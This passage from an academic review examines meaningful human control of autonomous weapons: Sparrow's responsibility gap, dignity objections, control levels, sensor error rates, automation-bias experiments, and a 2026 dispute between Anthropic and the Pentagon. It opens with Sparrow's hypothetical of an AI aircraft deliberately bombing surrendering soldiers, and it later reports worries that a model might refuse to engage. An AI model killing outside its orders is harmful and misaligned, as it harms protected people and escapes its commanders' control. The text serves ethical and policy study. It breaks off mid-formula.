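Tracing assumes that designers and commanders can arrange for somebody to answer for what a weapon does. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, an article that shares its title with Article 36's later paper, had argued that with a sufficiently autonomous weapon they cannot. He imagines an aircraft run by an artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no targeting error. Perhaps the system has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a charge of war crimes, and Sparrow asks whom we should put on trial instead. His argument runs as follows:

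1. Fighting a war justly requires that we can justly hold someone responsible for the deaths in it.
2. We cannot justly hold the programmers responsible, because the weapon learns and makes choices that they could neither predict nor control.
3. We cannot justly hold the commanding officer responsible, because her orders influence the weapon's choices without determining them.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible, because that would require us to be able to punish it, and it cannot suffer.
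5. There is no other candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He thinks that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody has to answer for killing them, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and what their reasons were. He compares the weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be blamed themselves.

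Sparrow's argument does not cover the radar munition. He thinks existing weapons resemble long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order accepts the risk of a stray shell. The responsibility gap arises only when weapons choose their targets in some fuller sense, which he admits remains somewhat mysterious.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. They have no doubt that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, is responsible for the killings those children carried out. They argue that giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, so those who deploy a machine with poor judgement are responsible for what it does.

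Simpson and Müller also deny that someone must be to blame for every wrongful death. An engineer builds a bridge to withstand the floods people can reasonably expect. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, people may die without anyone being to blame, and it was still right to build it. Simpson and Müller want regulators to set a similar "tolerance level" for autonomous weapons. Engineers would be responsible for building weapons that meet that level, and commanders for using them only in the conditions it allows. The bridge comparison works well for malfunctions. It fits Sparrow's bombing less well because nothing malfunctions there, so for that case they have to rely on the comparison with Kony.

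Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible. They suggest that a person of high enough standing could sign a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. Punishing that person would hardly be unfair, because they volunteered. But the relatives Sparrow describes wanted to know why the deaths happened as well as who was responsible, and a general who signed in advance may have no idea why the weapon fired. Crootof's war torts have a similar limit, since they would compensate victims without identifying anybody who deserves blame.

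Other philosophers think careful deployment closes the gap. Susanne Burri argues that the worry no longer applies if a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where it can recognise conditions that make killing permissible. For Johannes Himmelreich, the commander has the control she needs if she can give an order that would bring about the outcome in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not occur if she didn't give it. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, reply that she must then be confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it. She has less reason for that confidence if the weapon loiters for hours or meets other autonomous machines.

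Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, suggest that much of this dispute repeats an older one about how far responsibility depends on attitudes such as resentment and blame. If they are right, better engineering will not settle the current dispute.

### The dignity argument

Christof Heyns, a lawyer who was then a UN special rapporteur, and the philosopher Peter Asaro argue that killing by machine would violate human dignity even if everyone knew who was responsible. In their view, enemy soldiers keep their worth as persons even when the law allows others to kill them. The decision to kill one should therefore come from someone who can recognise that worth and sometimes hold back, and a machine can do neither. In *Filling the Empty Box*, Amoroso and Tamburrini write that people targeted by a machine lose any chance to appeal to the humanity they share with the other side.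 Asaro therefore wants a human to make a decision close to the time of each attack.

In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) argues that even in war we must acknowledge the personhood of those we fight. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, he says, nobody decides, in a fundamental sense, whether the target should live.

*Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, argues that this distinction between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory. Ekelhof's F-16 pilot never sees the people in the compound, and an artillery crew fires at coordinates. If their victims have no chance to appeal to shared humanity either, the dignity argument seems to condemn much of ordinary warfare. Its defenders can answer that somebody at headquarters at least considered that particular compound. They can also condemn some existing weapons, as Sparrow did in 2007 when he wrote that anti-personnel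 mines are wrong partly because nobody takes responsibility for deciding whom they kill.

Burri objects to the dignity argument on the grounds that a lion shows its prey no disrespect by hunting it, and neither does a robot by following its algorithm. Amoroso and Tamburrini think his objection reduces a decision about a life to a check on whether the target is legitimate. A simpler answer is that a person who releases a lion into a village can show disrespect even if the lion cannot, so the dignity argument works best as a complaint about the people who send the machine.

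Human soldiers do not always show respect. The roboticist Ronald Arkin counts freedom from fear, anger and frustration among the possible advantages of machines. A right to a human decision is worth less when the soldier deciding is terrified or wants revenge, although he can still change his mind.

### A drone that looks for one face

A small drone that uses face recognition to find and kill a named person shows the differences between these arguments more clearly than the radar munition does. The interview study of eight systems included a drone of this kind. Suppose officers identify a militia leader, load his photograph and release the drone over his town. It searches the streets without a radio link, matches a face and attacks.

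In one respect, people control this drone more closely than they control the munition. Somebody chose this man as an individual, perhaps after months of deliberation, whereas the munition's crew may not know which radar it will hit. Sparrow's complaint that nobody decides whether the target should live therefore does not fit this case well. If the drone kills the right man, there is little doubt about who is responsible.

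The drone does badly on tracking because the officers want to kill the man for his role in the militia, but the drone responds to the geometry of his face. His face stays the same if he raises his hands, lies wounded or picks up his daughter, so the drone's response does too. Like the classifier that relied on snow, the drone uses a feature that usually accompanies the one that matters. The man also has nobody to surrender to, so Heyns and Asaro's objection still applies even though a human selected him.

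Now suppose that a raiding party would kill a bystander or the wrong man in five operations out of a hundred, and the drone in only one. The figures are invented, but they show what divides philosophers. Simpson and Müller would ask whether the drone leaves non-combatants at lower risk than an all-human force would, and whether that risk is as low as technology allows. A lower total of deaths is not enough for them. They illustrate this with policies for a population of 20 million:

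| Policy | Risk of death | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Shift risk onto a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Remove risk for half | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Shifting the risk saves 29 lives, but it is objectionable because it puts a million people in five times as much danger for the sake of the others. Removing the risk for half the population is acceptable because everyone gains, though unequally. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could similarly remove the risk for the soldiers who stay at home and reduce it for civilians on the other side.

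Using face recognition on the drone could amount to the policy that Simpson and Müller object to. The software would probably misidentify people who look like the target, such as his brothers, and members of groups whose faces it distinguishes badly. The drone might be safer than a raid for the town as a whole but more dangerous for the brothers. By Simpson and Müller's standard, the officers would have to show that the brothers' risk had fallen too.

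Heyns and Asaro think a lower error rate does not answer the objection, because the machine also wrongs the person it correctly identifies. Sparrow's argument about responsibility does not depend on accuracy either. He grants that a child assassin might be more reliable than a bomb but still thinks it would be unethical to use the child. *Autonomous Killer Drones* (2016) rejects Sparrow's argument, and *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* holds that autonomous weapons are not morally problematic in principle. The latter also rejects Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's argument that moral reasoning cannot be reduced to code and that machines cannot act for the right reasons.

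Amoroso and Tamburrini take a position in between. A machine that outperforms soldiers on average may still make errors no soldier would, such as mistaking a school bus for an ostrich, so a person who checks each match could prevent some further deaths. This argument holds only as long as the person catches more errors than she adds. The argument from dignity applies either way, but its defenders have to accept that some bystanders the drone would have spared will die in raids.

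### From moral reasons to levels of control

Amoroso and Tamburrini require human control to serve all of these moral concerns at once. A person must act as a fail-safe who prevents a malfunctioning weapon from harming civilians, be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives.

How much control this takes depends on the weapon, so they propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part describes what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works. The "then" part sets one of their five levels of control:

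| Level of control | When the rules would allow it |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2: a person selects the target, or chooses among several that a program suggests | By default, for every weapon |
| 3: a person approves the program's choice | Against targets that planners have already identified, or against people in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
| 4: a supervisor can abort | For purely defensive weapons that fire at objects, such as Iron Dome |
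| 5: nobody takes part after activation | Never, unless the limits on area and time are so tight that people can reliably trace the targeting decisions to a human |

States would have to agree on every exception to the default. Loitering, learning and swarming all move a weapon towards the top of the table because they make its behaviour harder to predict. The proposal has become stricter. In an earlier version from 2019, *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini were willing to consider level 4 for weapons that defend any site or vehicle with people in it.

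The rules are so strict that Amoroso and Tamburrini would not make an exception even for the British Brimstone missile. In one mode, it searches a box that the operator has marked and attacks a target it finds there. The missile cannot loiter, so the operator must believe that the box contains valid targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that the Royal Air Force had the missile modified for Afghanistan so that people could select targets with a laser.

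The face-recognition drone is hard to classify under this scheme. Officers selected the man, which suggests level 1, but the drone finds and identifies him without them, which suggests level 5. Because the planners fixed the target in advance, the rules would probably require level 3, so somebody would have to look at the man and his surroundings before the attack. That person could notice his raised hands or his daughter. The check would protect his brother less well if the person trusted the drone's match.

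### One phrase, several ideas

By default, Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow the radar munition to be launched even over empty sea, and they would need persuading that a two-hour limit is tight enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions can allow the same launch, though both pairs call the standard they defend "meaningful human control".

The philosopher Scott Robbins argued in 2023 that "meaningful human control" covers so many ideas that people who use the phrase should specify which they mean. "Meaningful" may describe the control, the person who has it, or the things in life that people should decide for themselves. The "human" may be a designer, an operator, a government or someone whom the system affects. "Control" may apply to training data, inputs, outputs or where people may use the system. Robbins also reads the tracking condition as allowing a machine to exercise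 human-like control with no person involved in a particular decision. He is right about tracking alone, but the tracing condition still requires a person who understands the system and answers for it.

More recent work has tried to refine the two conditions while keeping the phrase. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* points out that a system can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly but miss more distant ones. The paper is not about weapons, but its point applies to the munition. If the two governments sign a ceasefire an hour after launch, the munition keeps searching for the signature its operator entered.

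Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, raises the harder problem that the relevant reasons, weighed against one another, sometimes do not single out one best action. A more capable weapon might be able to strike a radar now, at some risk to a farmhouse, or wait for the radar to move, at some risk to friendly pilots. Both choices may be defensible. A weapon that responds to every relevant reason must still do one or the other, and its commander could explain why either was permissible but not why the weapon took one rather than the other. Programmers could add a tie-breaking rule, but they would then be deciding whether to put the pilots or the farmer's family at risk long before anyone knew about either.

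## What do engineers and AI researchers look for?

Engineers turn human control into properties that someone can specify, build and test: the conditions in which a weapon is supposed to work, its error rates in those conditions, how predictably it behaves, a way to stop it, and records of who decided what. A programmer writing a tie-breaking rule, for example, has to make it definite even while philosophers are still arguing about the reasons behind it.

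This makes some claims about control much easier to check. It is hard to test whether a commander "understands" a weapon, but a test team with enough time and radars can find out whether the weapon's sensor mistakes a ship's navigation radar for the target radar more than once in 10,000 cases. The risk is that engineers measure what is easy to measure and neglect the lawyer's or philosopher's original concern.

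### Four properties

A group at Delft tried to avoid this by starting from the tracking and tracing conditions and working towards engineering. *Meaningful human control*, by Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues from fields including computer science, philosophy and design, proposes four properties that a system of people and AI should have. Its examples are self-driving cars and hiring software, but the anti-radar munition is also a good test of the properties.

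The first property is an explicit domain of use. Car makers already define an "operational design domain", meaning the roads, weather and traffic in which the automation is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a moral part, which covers where the system *ought* to operate as well as where it can, and require a means of keeping the system inside the domain. The technical part is easy for the munition, because a geofence (software that holds an aircraft within set boundaries) can confine it to the search area and a timer can end the search after two hours. The moral part might include a rule such as "no civilians within 200 metres of the radar", but nothing on board can detect a breach, so the crew can only pick an area where one is unlikely. The Delft group accepts that moral boundaries will stay blurred, so people must remain free to decide not to use a system at all.

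The second property is that the people and the machine have compatible pictures of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. The crew pictures an enemy air defence battery, while the munition stores a signal pattern and a boundary on a map. These can be compatible enough at launch, provided the crew knows what else might transmit the same pattern. They must also stay compatible as things change, but if the crew learns after launch that a column of refugees has stopped beside the radar, it cannot pass this on to the munition.

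The next rule is that people should be responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and should have authority only over what they are able to control. A driver who is legally allowed to take over from a self-driving car but has stopped paying attention has the authority to control it but not the ability. The munition's operator has both until launch and neither afterwards. Under this rule, she can be held responsible for launching with two-day-old reconnaissance, but not for failing to abort. If her commander ordered the launch and withheld newer reconnaissance from her, he bears most of the responsibility.

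The last property is a link between the machine's actions and human decisions. Anyone who makes a morally significant decision about the system's design or use should know at the time that they are responsible for it. Investigators should also be able to trace an outcome back to the decisions that led to it. The crew can record who entered the signature, who approved the area and what they knew, but the munition destroys its memory when it explodes. If it hits a civilian radar, investigators may never learn whether the sensor misread the signal or the radar transmitted a matching one. A small transmitter that reported the match just before the dive would solve much of this problem, even if nobody could reply.

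None of the four properties has a defined threshold, such as how often the sensor may be wrong, so designers have to look for one elsewhere.

### What 99% accuracy means

Suppose a sensor recognises 99% of real targets and correctly ignores 99% of everything else. If it searches an area containing 1,000 objects, one of which is a real target, it will almost certainly find the target. It will also raise an alarm for about 1% of the other 999 objects, or roughly ten false alarms for each true one.

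The general formula is:

share of alarms that are right = (*p* × *s*) / (*p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

Here *p* is the proportion of objects that are targets, *s* is the share of targets that the sensor recognises, and *f* is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. With *s* at 99% and *f* at 1%, the result depends heavily on how rare the targets are:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Expected true alarms | Expected false alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
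|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 9 | 92% |
| 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 9.99 | 9% |

The sensor is the same in every row, so a commander who knows only that it is "99% accurate" does not know how often the weapon will attack the wrong thing. In the last row, true alarms would outnumber false ones by ten to one only if the sensor wrongly flagged no more than about one object in 10,000.

What happens after an alarm also matters. If the sensor reports to an analyst, ten false alarms take up some of the analyst's time. The munition dives onto its first match, so with these figures it would have about one chance in ten of hitting its intended radar. The figures are invented, and a radar signature may be far more distinctive than they imply. The calculation also treats errors as evenly spread, but real errors tend to cluster. A sensor that confuses its target with one model of civilian radar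 could work perfectly in one region and fail every time in another where that model is in use.

*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* argues that nobody can say how reliable a weapon is without specifying the task and the user. A rifle, for example, jams more often in a sandy desert than in a temperate forest, and less often if a trained marine keeps clearing the sand out. Anti-radiation missiles generally lock onto the strongest radio source in their field of view and cannot tell a civilian source from a military one. If a crew fires one where both kinds are transmitting, the missile may well destroy the civilian source. In that case, the article argues, the missile has behaved predictably and the crew has been negligent.

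This correction is useful because it makes the crew's training and knowledge of the area part of the weapon's reliability. But it could also become an excuse, since no result could ever show that a weapon is unreliable if every wrong hit counts as misuse. To prevent this, makers would have to state the conditions and training in advance, much as the Delft group proposes, and count everything that goes wrong within those limits as a failure of the weapon.

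### Certification in place of supervision

Mary Cummings was one of the US Navy's first female fighter pilots and is now a professor of engineering at George Mason University. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), an article for Technology and Society magazine, she calls for "meaningful human certification" of weapons before use and says that meaningful human control may be a red herring.

She discusses two accidents in which people made all the important decisions. In 1999 the US Air Force bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away, but the Central Intelligence Agency had supplied the wrong coordinates. In 1994 American F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. A controller on a radar aircraft had cleared the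 helicopters to enter the area, but another controller on the same aircraft, who was talking to the F-15s, did not know. One investigation counted 130 human errors.

Planners usually have days or weeks to study a fixed building, and Cummings thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile already hits such targets more reliably than a pilot. The most meaningful human control then comes when officials approve the target. The F-15 pilots, by contrast, had to identify moving aircraft under time pressure, which people do badly. In 2019 she judged that machines did it even worse, so people had to keep that task for the time being.

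Her certification has two layers. Officials certify that a target is legitimate under specified conditions. Makers and armed forces must then prove, through rigorous testing, that the weapon identifies such targets and responds to unexpected events better than humans would in similar circumstances, and that it is secure against hackers. She would also abolish American weapons makers' protection from liability for battlefield accidents. If a weapon passed, she thinks there would be an obligation to use it.

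The radar munition would get a mixed result. It compares signals according to fixed rules, which engineers can test much more thoroughly than software that has learned from data. But it cannot respond to unexpected events, and the officials would have certified a type of radar without knowing which particular radar the munition would hit. The embassy case also shows a limit of the proposal. The bomb went where its users sent it, so better testing of the bomb would not have helped, and the officials who approved the wrong target were not under the time pressure that a pilot faces.

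Cummings concedes a larger difficulty, which is that engineers do not yet know how to certify software that learns. Armies rarely publish their failures, so Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us about Incorporating AI into Weapons*, turns to cars. She sorts the crashes of self-driving cars in California in 2023 into four groups:

- 50% were possible false detections, in which the car braked for an obstacle that was not there and another vehicle hit it from behind.
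- 33% followed unexpected actions by other people.
- 10% were missed detections.
- 7% were planning mistakes.

Developers had anticipated only the two smallest groups. The others became apparent once the cars were on real roads, so Cummings wants governments to pay for physical test ranges rather than rely on simulation.

The 50% is probably too high. By her own figures, about 30% of crashes involving human drivers are also rear-end collisions. If the remaining self-driving crashes followed the same pattern, false detections would account for closer to three in ten. These shares also do not show whether self-driving cars crash more or less often than human drivers. But the case for test ranges does not depend on the exact percentage. In late 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a self-driving car made by Cruise. The car braked and struck her, then dragged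 her about 20 feet underneath it while pulling over to the kerb. None of its sensors could detect her there, and its software did not infer her position from the collision it had just registered. A tester who checked only whether the car braked for pedestrians would have missed this failure.

Cummings goes further in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*, calling for a moratorium on using generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, to control any weapon until researchers can predict when it will make things up. Part of her evidence is out of date. She cites tests in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, failed at mathematics and at planning routes, but AI systems in 2026 have proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. GPT-4's scores are also not a good guide to how current models reason about space.

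However, a model that can prove theorems may still fail to recognise a vehicle on its side in smoke. Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues (2025) warn that AI weapons may misclassify targets in unfamiliar conditions, and *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), from The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, judged generative AI too immature and brittle for weapons. Both predate the models of late 2026. Armies publish few of their test results, so outsiders have little evidence of how far the newer models have overcome these problems.

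Cummings also writes that a neural network gives a different output every time, even for the same input. That is often true of chatbots, which generate text partly at random, but a trained image classifier normally gives the same picture the same label. It may, however, give a slightly different picture a different label. A tester therefore learns little by showing it the same picture of a tank a thousand times, and needs pictures of a thousand different tanks and of many things that look like tanks.

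### When the missile arrives in seconds

Testing beforehand matters most when nobody could intervene in time. If a missile flies towards a ship at 700 metres per second and the ship's gun can hit it from two kilometres away, the gun has less than three seconds to stop it. Cummings puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying full attention. If the gun needs a person's approval to fire, that delay alone takes up about a sixth of the available time, before the person has done any thinking.

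It is also unclear what the person would think about. If the screen shows only a track that the computer has already classified as a missile, the person has nothing to check the classification against. They can approve every time, which adds only delay, or hesitate and risk the ship. Approval adds judgement only if the person has information that the computer lacks, and time to use it. For example, the captain may know that a friendly helicopter is due back with a broken transponder. She can use that knowledge much better a few minutes before the gun would need approval to fire, by blocking it from firing along the helicopter's approach or keeping it on manual until the helicopter has landed. Human control of such a gun consists mainly of deciding when to switch it on, which directions it covers and what counts as a threat.

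Many supporters of human control accept this. In *Top Myths and Facts on Human Control of Autonomous Weapons*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Jones (2020) says that a requirement of human control would not outlaw missile defence because its targets are not human. This reasoning is somewhat incomplete, because many systems that can shoot down a missile can also shoot down an airliner and kill its passengers.

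The example also may not extend far to other weapons. An essay from the Hoover Institution (2025) notes that the Phalanx gun and the Patriot missile system meet the American definition of autonomy without containing any AI in the modern sense. Their designers could write down what a threat looks like, because few harmless objects fly very fast straight at a warship. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper urging Congress to legislate, argues that the most urgent issue is now the spread of modern AI into many more settings than those where these earlier, bounded systems were used. A gun's success against missiles over open water is weak evidence about a weapon that looks for fighters in a town. In the town, a person will also often have time to check the target, and there will be more for them to notice.

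### Could machines follow the law better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued since the 2000s that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the law of war. A robot has no life to protect, so it can wait longer than a frightened soldier would to be sure of its target before firing. Arkin designed an "ethical governor", software that checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and blocks any attack that breaks one.

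Arkin's governor can only apply its rules to the information it receives. If the vision software labels a farmer's shovel as a rifle, an attack on the farmer may satisfy every rule. The governor therefore needs the low error rates that Cummings wants makers to prove. Arkin has supported a moratorium until machines can meet a high standard.

Devitt (2021), in *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, also suggests that machines may in time reason about many aspects of distinction and proportionality faster and more thoroughly than people. If a child walks into a targeted building after launch, a weapon that can notice her and abort seems better than one that cannot. But Devitt also asks what a weapon would need to *know* before an attack was justified, and a lucky guess does not count as knowledge. For example, a drone might normally identify targets using its own camera,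 a human operator and separate intelligence reports. If jamming leaves it with only the camera, it may have to withdraw, even if the camera has identified the target correctly. Engineers like this sort of requirement because they can test it by cutting the links and observing what the drone does.

Other AI researchers want such weapons banned. In July 2015, a large group of AI and robotics researchers published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, a 2016 memorandum to diplomats from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, repeated a warning from AI experts that fully autonomous weapons could arrive within "years, not decades". In 2017, founders of robotics and AI companies sent their own letter to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Finding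 out how many AI researchers agree with these letters would take a survey.

The 2015 letter warned that autonomous weapons would be cheap to mass-produce, would reach the black market, and would suit assassins and dictators. Its argument did not depend mainly on the machines making mistakes. Better sensors would therefore strengthen Arkin's case but would not address the letter's concerns, since a cheap weapon that reliably finds its victim is even more useful to an assassin.

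Cummings objects that formal bans do not stop rogue actors. In her 2026 paper, she also argues that banning AI in weapons is impractical because the same AI runs household devices and plans routes for airliners. This second objection is weaker than it looks, because many ingredients of chemical weapons also have civilian uses, and most states have banned the weapons while keeping the chemicals. But inspectors can check for a stockpile of nerve agent much more easily than for a software update that removes human control from a drone.

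### What AI companies said in 2026

In July 2025, the Pentagon announced awards of $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI for advanced AI models (Klare, 2026). The following February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He accepts that fully autonomous weapons may one day prove critical to national defence, but says that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He writes that the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on making them more reliable. In remarks that WBUR (2026) broadcast, he spoke of a "basic unpredictability" in AI models that nobody had solved.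 He also asked who would oversee a large army of drones if no soldiers were deciding whom to shoot, a concern that would remain even if the models were more reliable.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell asked Anthropic to let the Pentagon use Claude for "all lawful purposes" and denied that it wanted weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ASIS International. On 27 February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a post quoted by Common Dreams that the Pentagon must have "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose, and he ordered officials to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic replied that no punishment would change its position.

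Taken literally, the two sides' statements about the weapons of 2026 were similar, since neither side said it wanted Claude to run one without any human involvement. They disagreed about the contract. American policy prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, so "all lawful purposes" could include fully autonomous ones whenever the Pentagon decided it wanted them.

Missile defence came up repeatedly in the dispute. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the two sides gave very different accounts of a conversation about a hypothetical nuclear strike on the United States. SecurityWeek reported comments on the Golden Dome missile defence project by Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He wanted a supplier who was "not going to wig out in the middle", and he described levels of autonomy that would vary with the risk.

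A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The majority reasoned that Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through Claude's training, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system might "fail to engage". The dissenting judge thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. A judge in California had sided with Anthropic in a related case in August. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and that employees of OpenAI and Google had filed a brief supporting it in their personal capacities.

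Amodei and the Pentagon both complained about unreliability, but Amodei worried mainly about a weapon that attacks the wrong people, and the Pentagon about one that does not fire when it should. With a sensor, engineers can usually reduce one of these errors by accepting more of the other, because they can raise or lower the threshold at which it reports a target. For a missile shield over a city, where one missed warhead could kill hundreds of thousands of people, a designer might tolerate many false alarms if each one wasted only an interceptor, but the same threshold on a drone that hunts people in a street would kill bystanders. Adjusting a threshold may not fix a refusal that a company has trained into a model, because the model may have recognised the target correctly.

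## What do human-factors researchers look for?

Human-factors researchers ask whether a person can do what a control arrangement requires, given the time, information and workload they will have in practice. Suppose an engineer has shown that an abort button stops a weapon within a tenth of a second. A human-factors researcher will want to know whether an operator who has watched a quiet screen for two hours would notice a problem in time to press the button.

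Rules that only require a person in the loop tend to skip this step. Bode (2025) warns in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that such a person may give a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision.

### Too much to do and too little

Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening, what it means and what will happen next. The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, lost situation awareness on 3 July 1988, when they mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing. According to *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner,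 but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Workload is the demand that tasks make on a person's time and attention. A crude way to measure it is to divide the time the tasks need by the time available. Once the result passes 1, people have to rush or drop something, and checks are easy to skip because nothing goes wrong straight away. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes between learning of a possible air threat and deciding to fire, and he was fighting Iranian gunboats at the same time.

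Having too little to do is also a problem. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked volunteers to spend two hours watching a pointer move in small steps round a blank clock face, and to press a key whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and about 25% in the second, a decline researchers call a loss of vigilance.

Under the proposal to give the radar munition a radio link, an operator would watch an uneventful map for up to two hours before the munition found a signal and dived. If the dive took 15 seconds, the operator would have that long to notice it, work out who was near the radar and decide whether to abort. An alarm would help them notice the dive, but they would still have to do the rest in that time.

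### The Patriot shootdowns

Automation bias became a military concern after two accidents during the invasion of Iraq. On 23 March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. Ten days later, another Patriot missile shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

The British inquiry into the first accident found that a symbol on the Patriot crew's screen had identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained Patriot operators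 to trust the software.

Automation bias was probably only part of the cause. Because the Tornado had not answered the query, even a more sceptical crew would have had little evidence that it was friendly. The actual crew also believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting must have seemed dangerous.

### How often do people follow a machine that is wrong?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a simulated drone mission. In the first experiment, 135 people saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a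 missile.

Participants' first answers were right 72.1% of the time. When the robot disagreed, they reversed 58.3% of their answers and their accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than chance. They could study the picture for as long as they liked, but the symbol had gone, so extra time gave them nothing new to check. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to reproduce real military procedure, but their result suggests that a rule requiring "enough time to deliberate" will not help much if the operator has no independent evidence.

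People resist bad advice better when they can check it. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 US Army cadets at West Point seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft from the shape of their wings and tail. An AI or a human analyst then offered advice. The comparison group was 702 civilians of similar age and education in nine countries. On the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of all trials and civilians in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%, far below the 58.3% in the robot experiment.

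Kahn and colleagues cautiously suggest that military education explains the cadets' advantage. But the cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, and the cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with the civilians' 52%. Their advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, though the groups may differ in other ways. Both groups also changed their answers almost as often in response to a human analyst as to the AI, so some of what looks like automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice.

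The study also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make distrust a much bigger problem than over-trust. This figure is probably too high. The AI was right in roughly half of the cadets' 516 trials, and the study counts 229 rejections of correct advice, which is nearly nine in ten of the trials where the AI was right. The study counts advice as followed only if people switch their answer, so the rejections seem to include many trials in which cadets were already right and had no reason to switch.

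Timing may matter too. *The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026), which has a co-author at a British defence laboratory, describes an experiment in which 17 people looked for targets from a virtual drone. An AI coloured the marker around each object red for a target or blue for a non-target, and participants had about two and a half seconds to respond.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
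|---|---|---|
| Instant, less accurate AI | 87.1% | 50.2% |
| Delayed, more accurate AI | 90.3% | 61.1% |

The table gives the participants' accuracy. The delay may have let them form their own view first, but the delayed AI was also more accurate, so timing may not explain the whole difference. Baker and colleagues then simulated groups on a computer by combining the answers of eight people at a time. When the AI was wrong, these groups were 100% accurate with the delayed AI but only about 74% accurate with the instant one. Adding reviewers helps less if the same cue has misled them all.

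These figures allow a rough estimate of when a human check is useful. If the instant AI is right in a share *q* of cases, the person using it is right in a share

0.871*q* + 0.502(1 − *q*)

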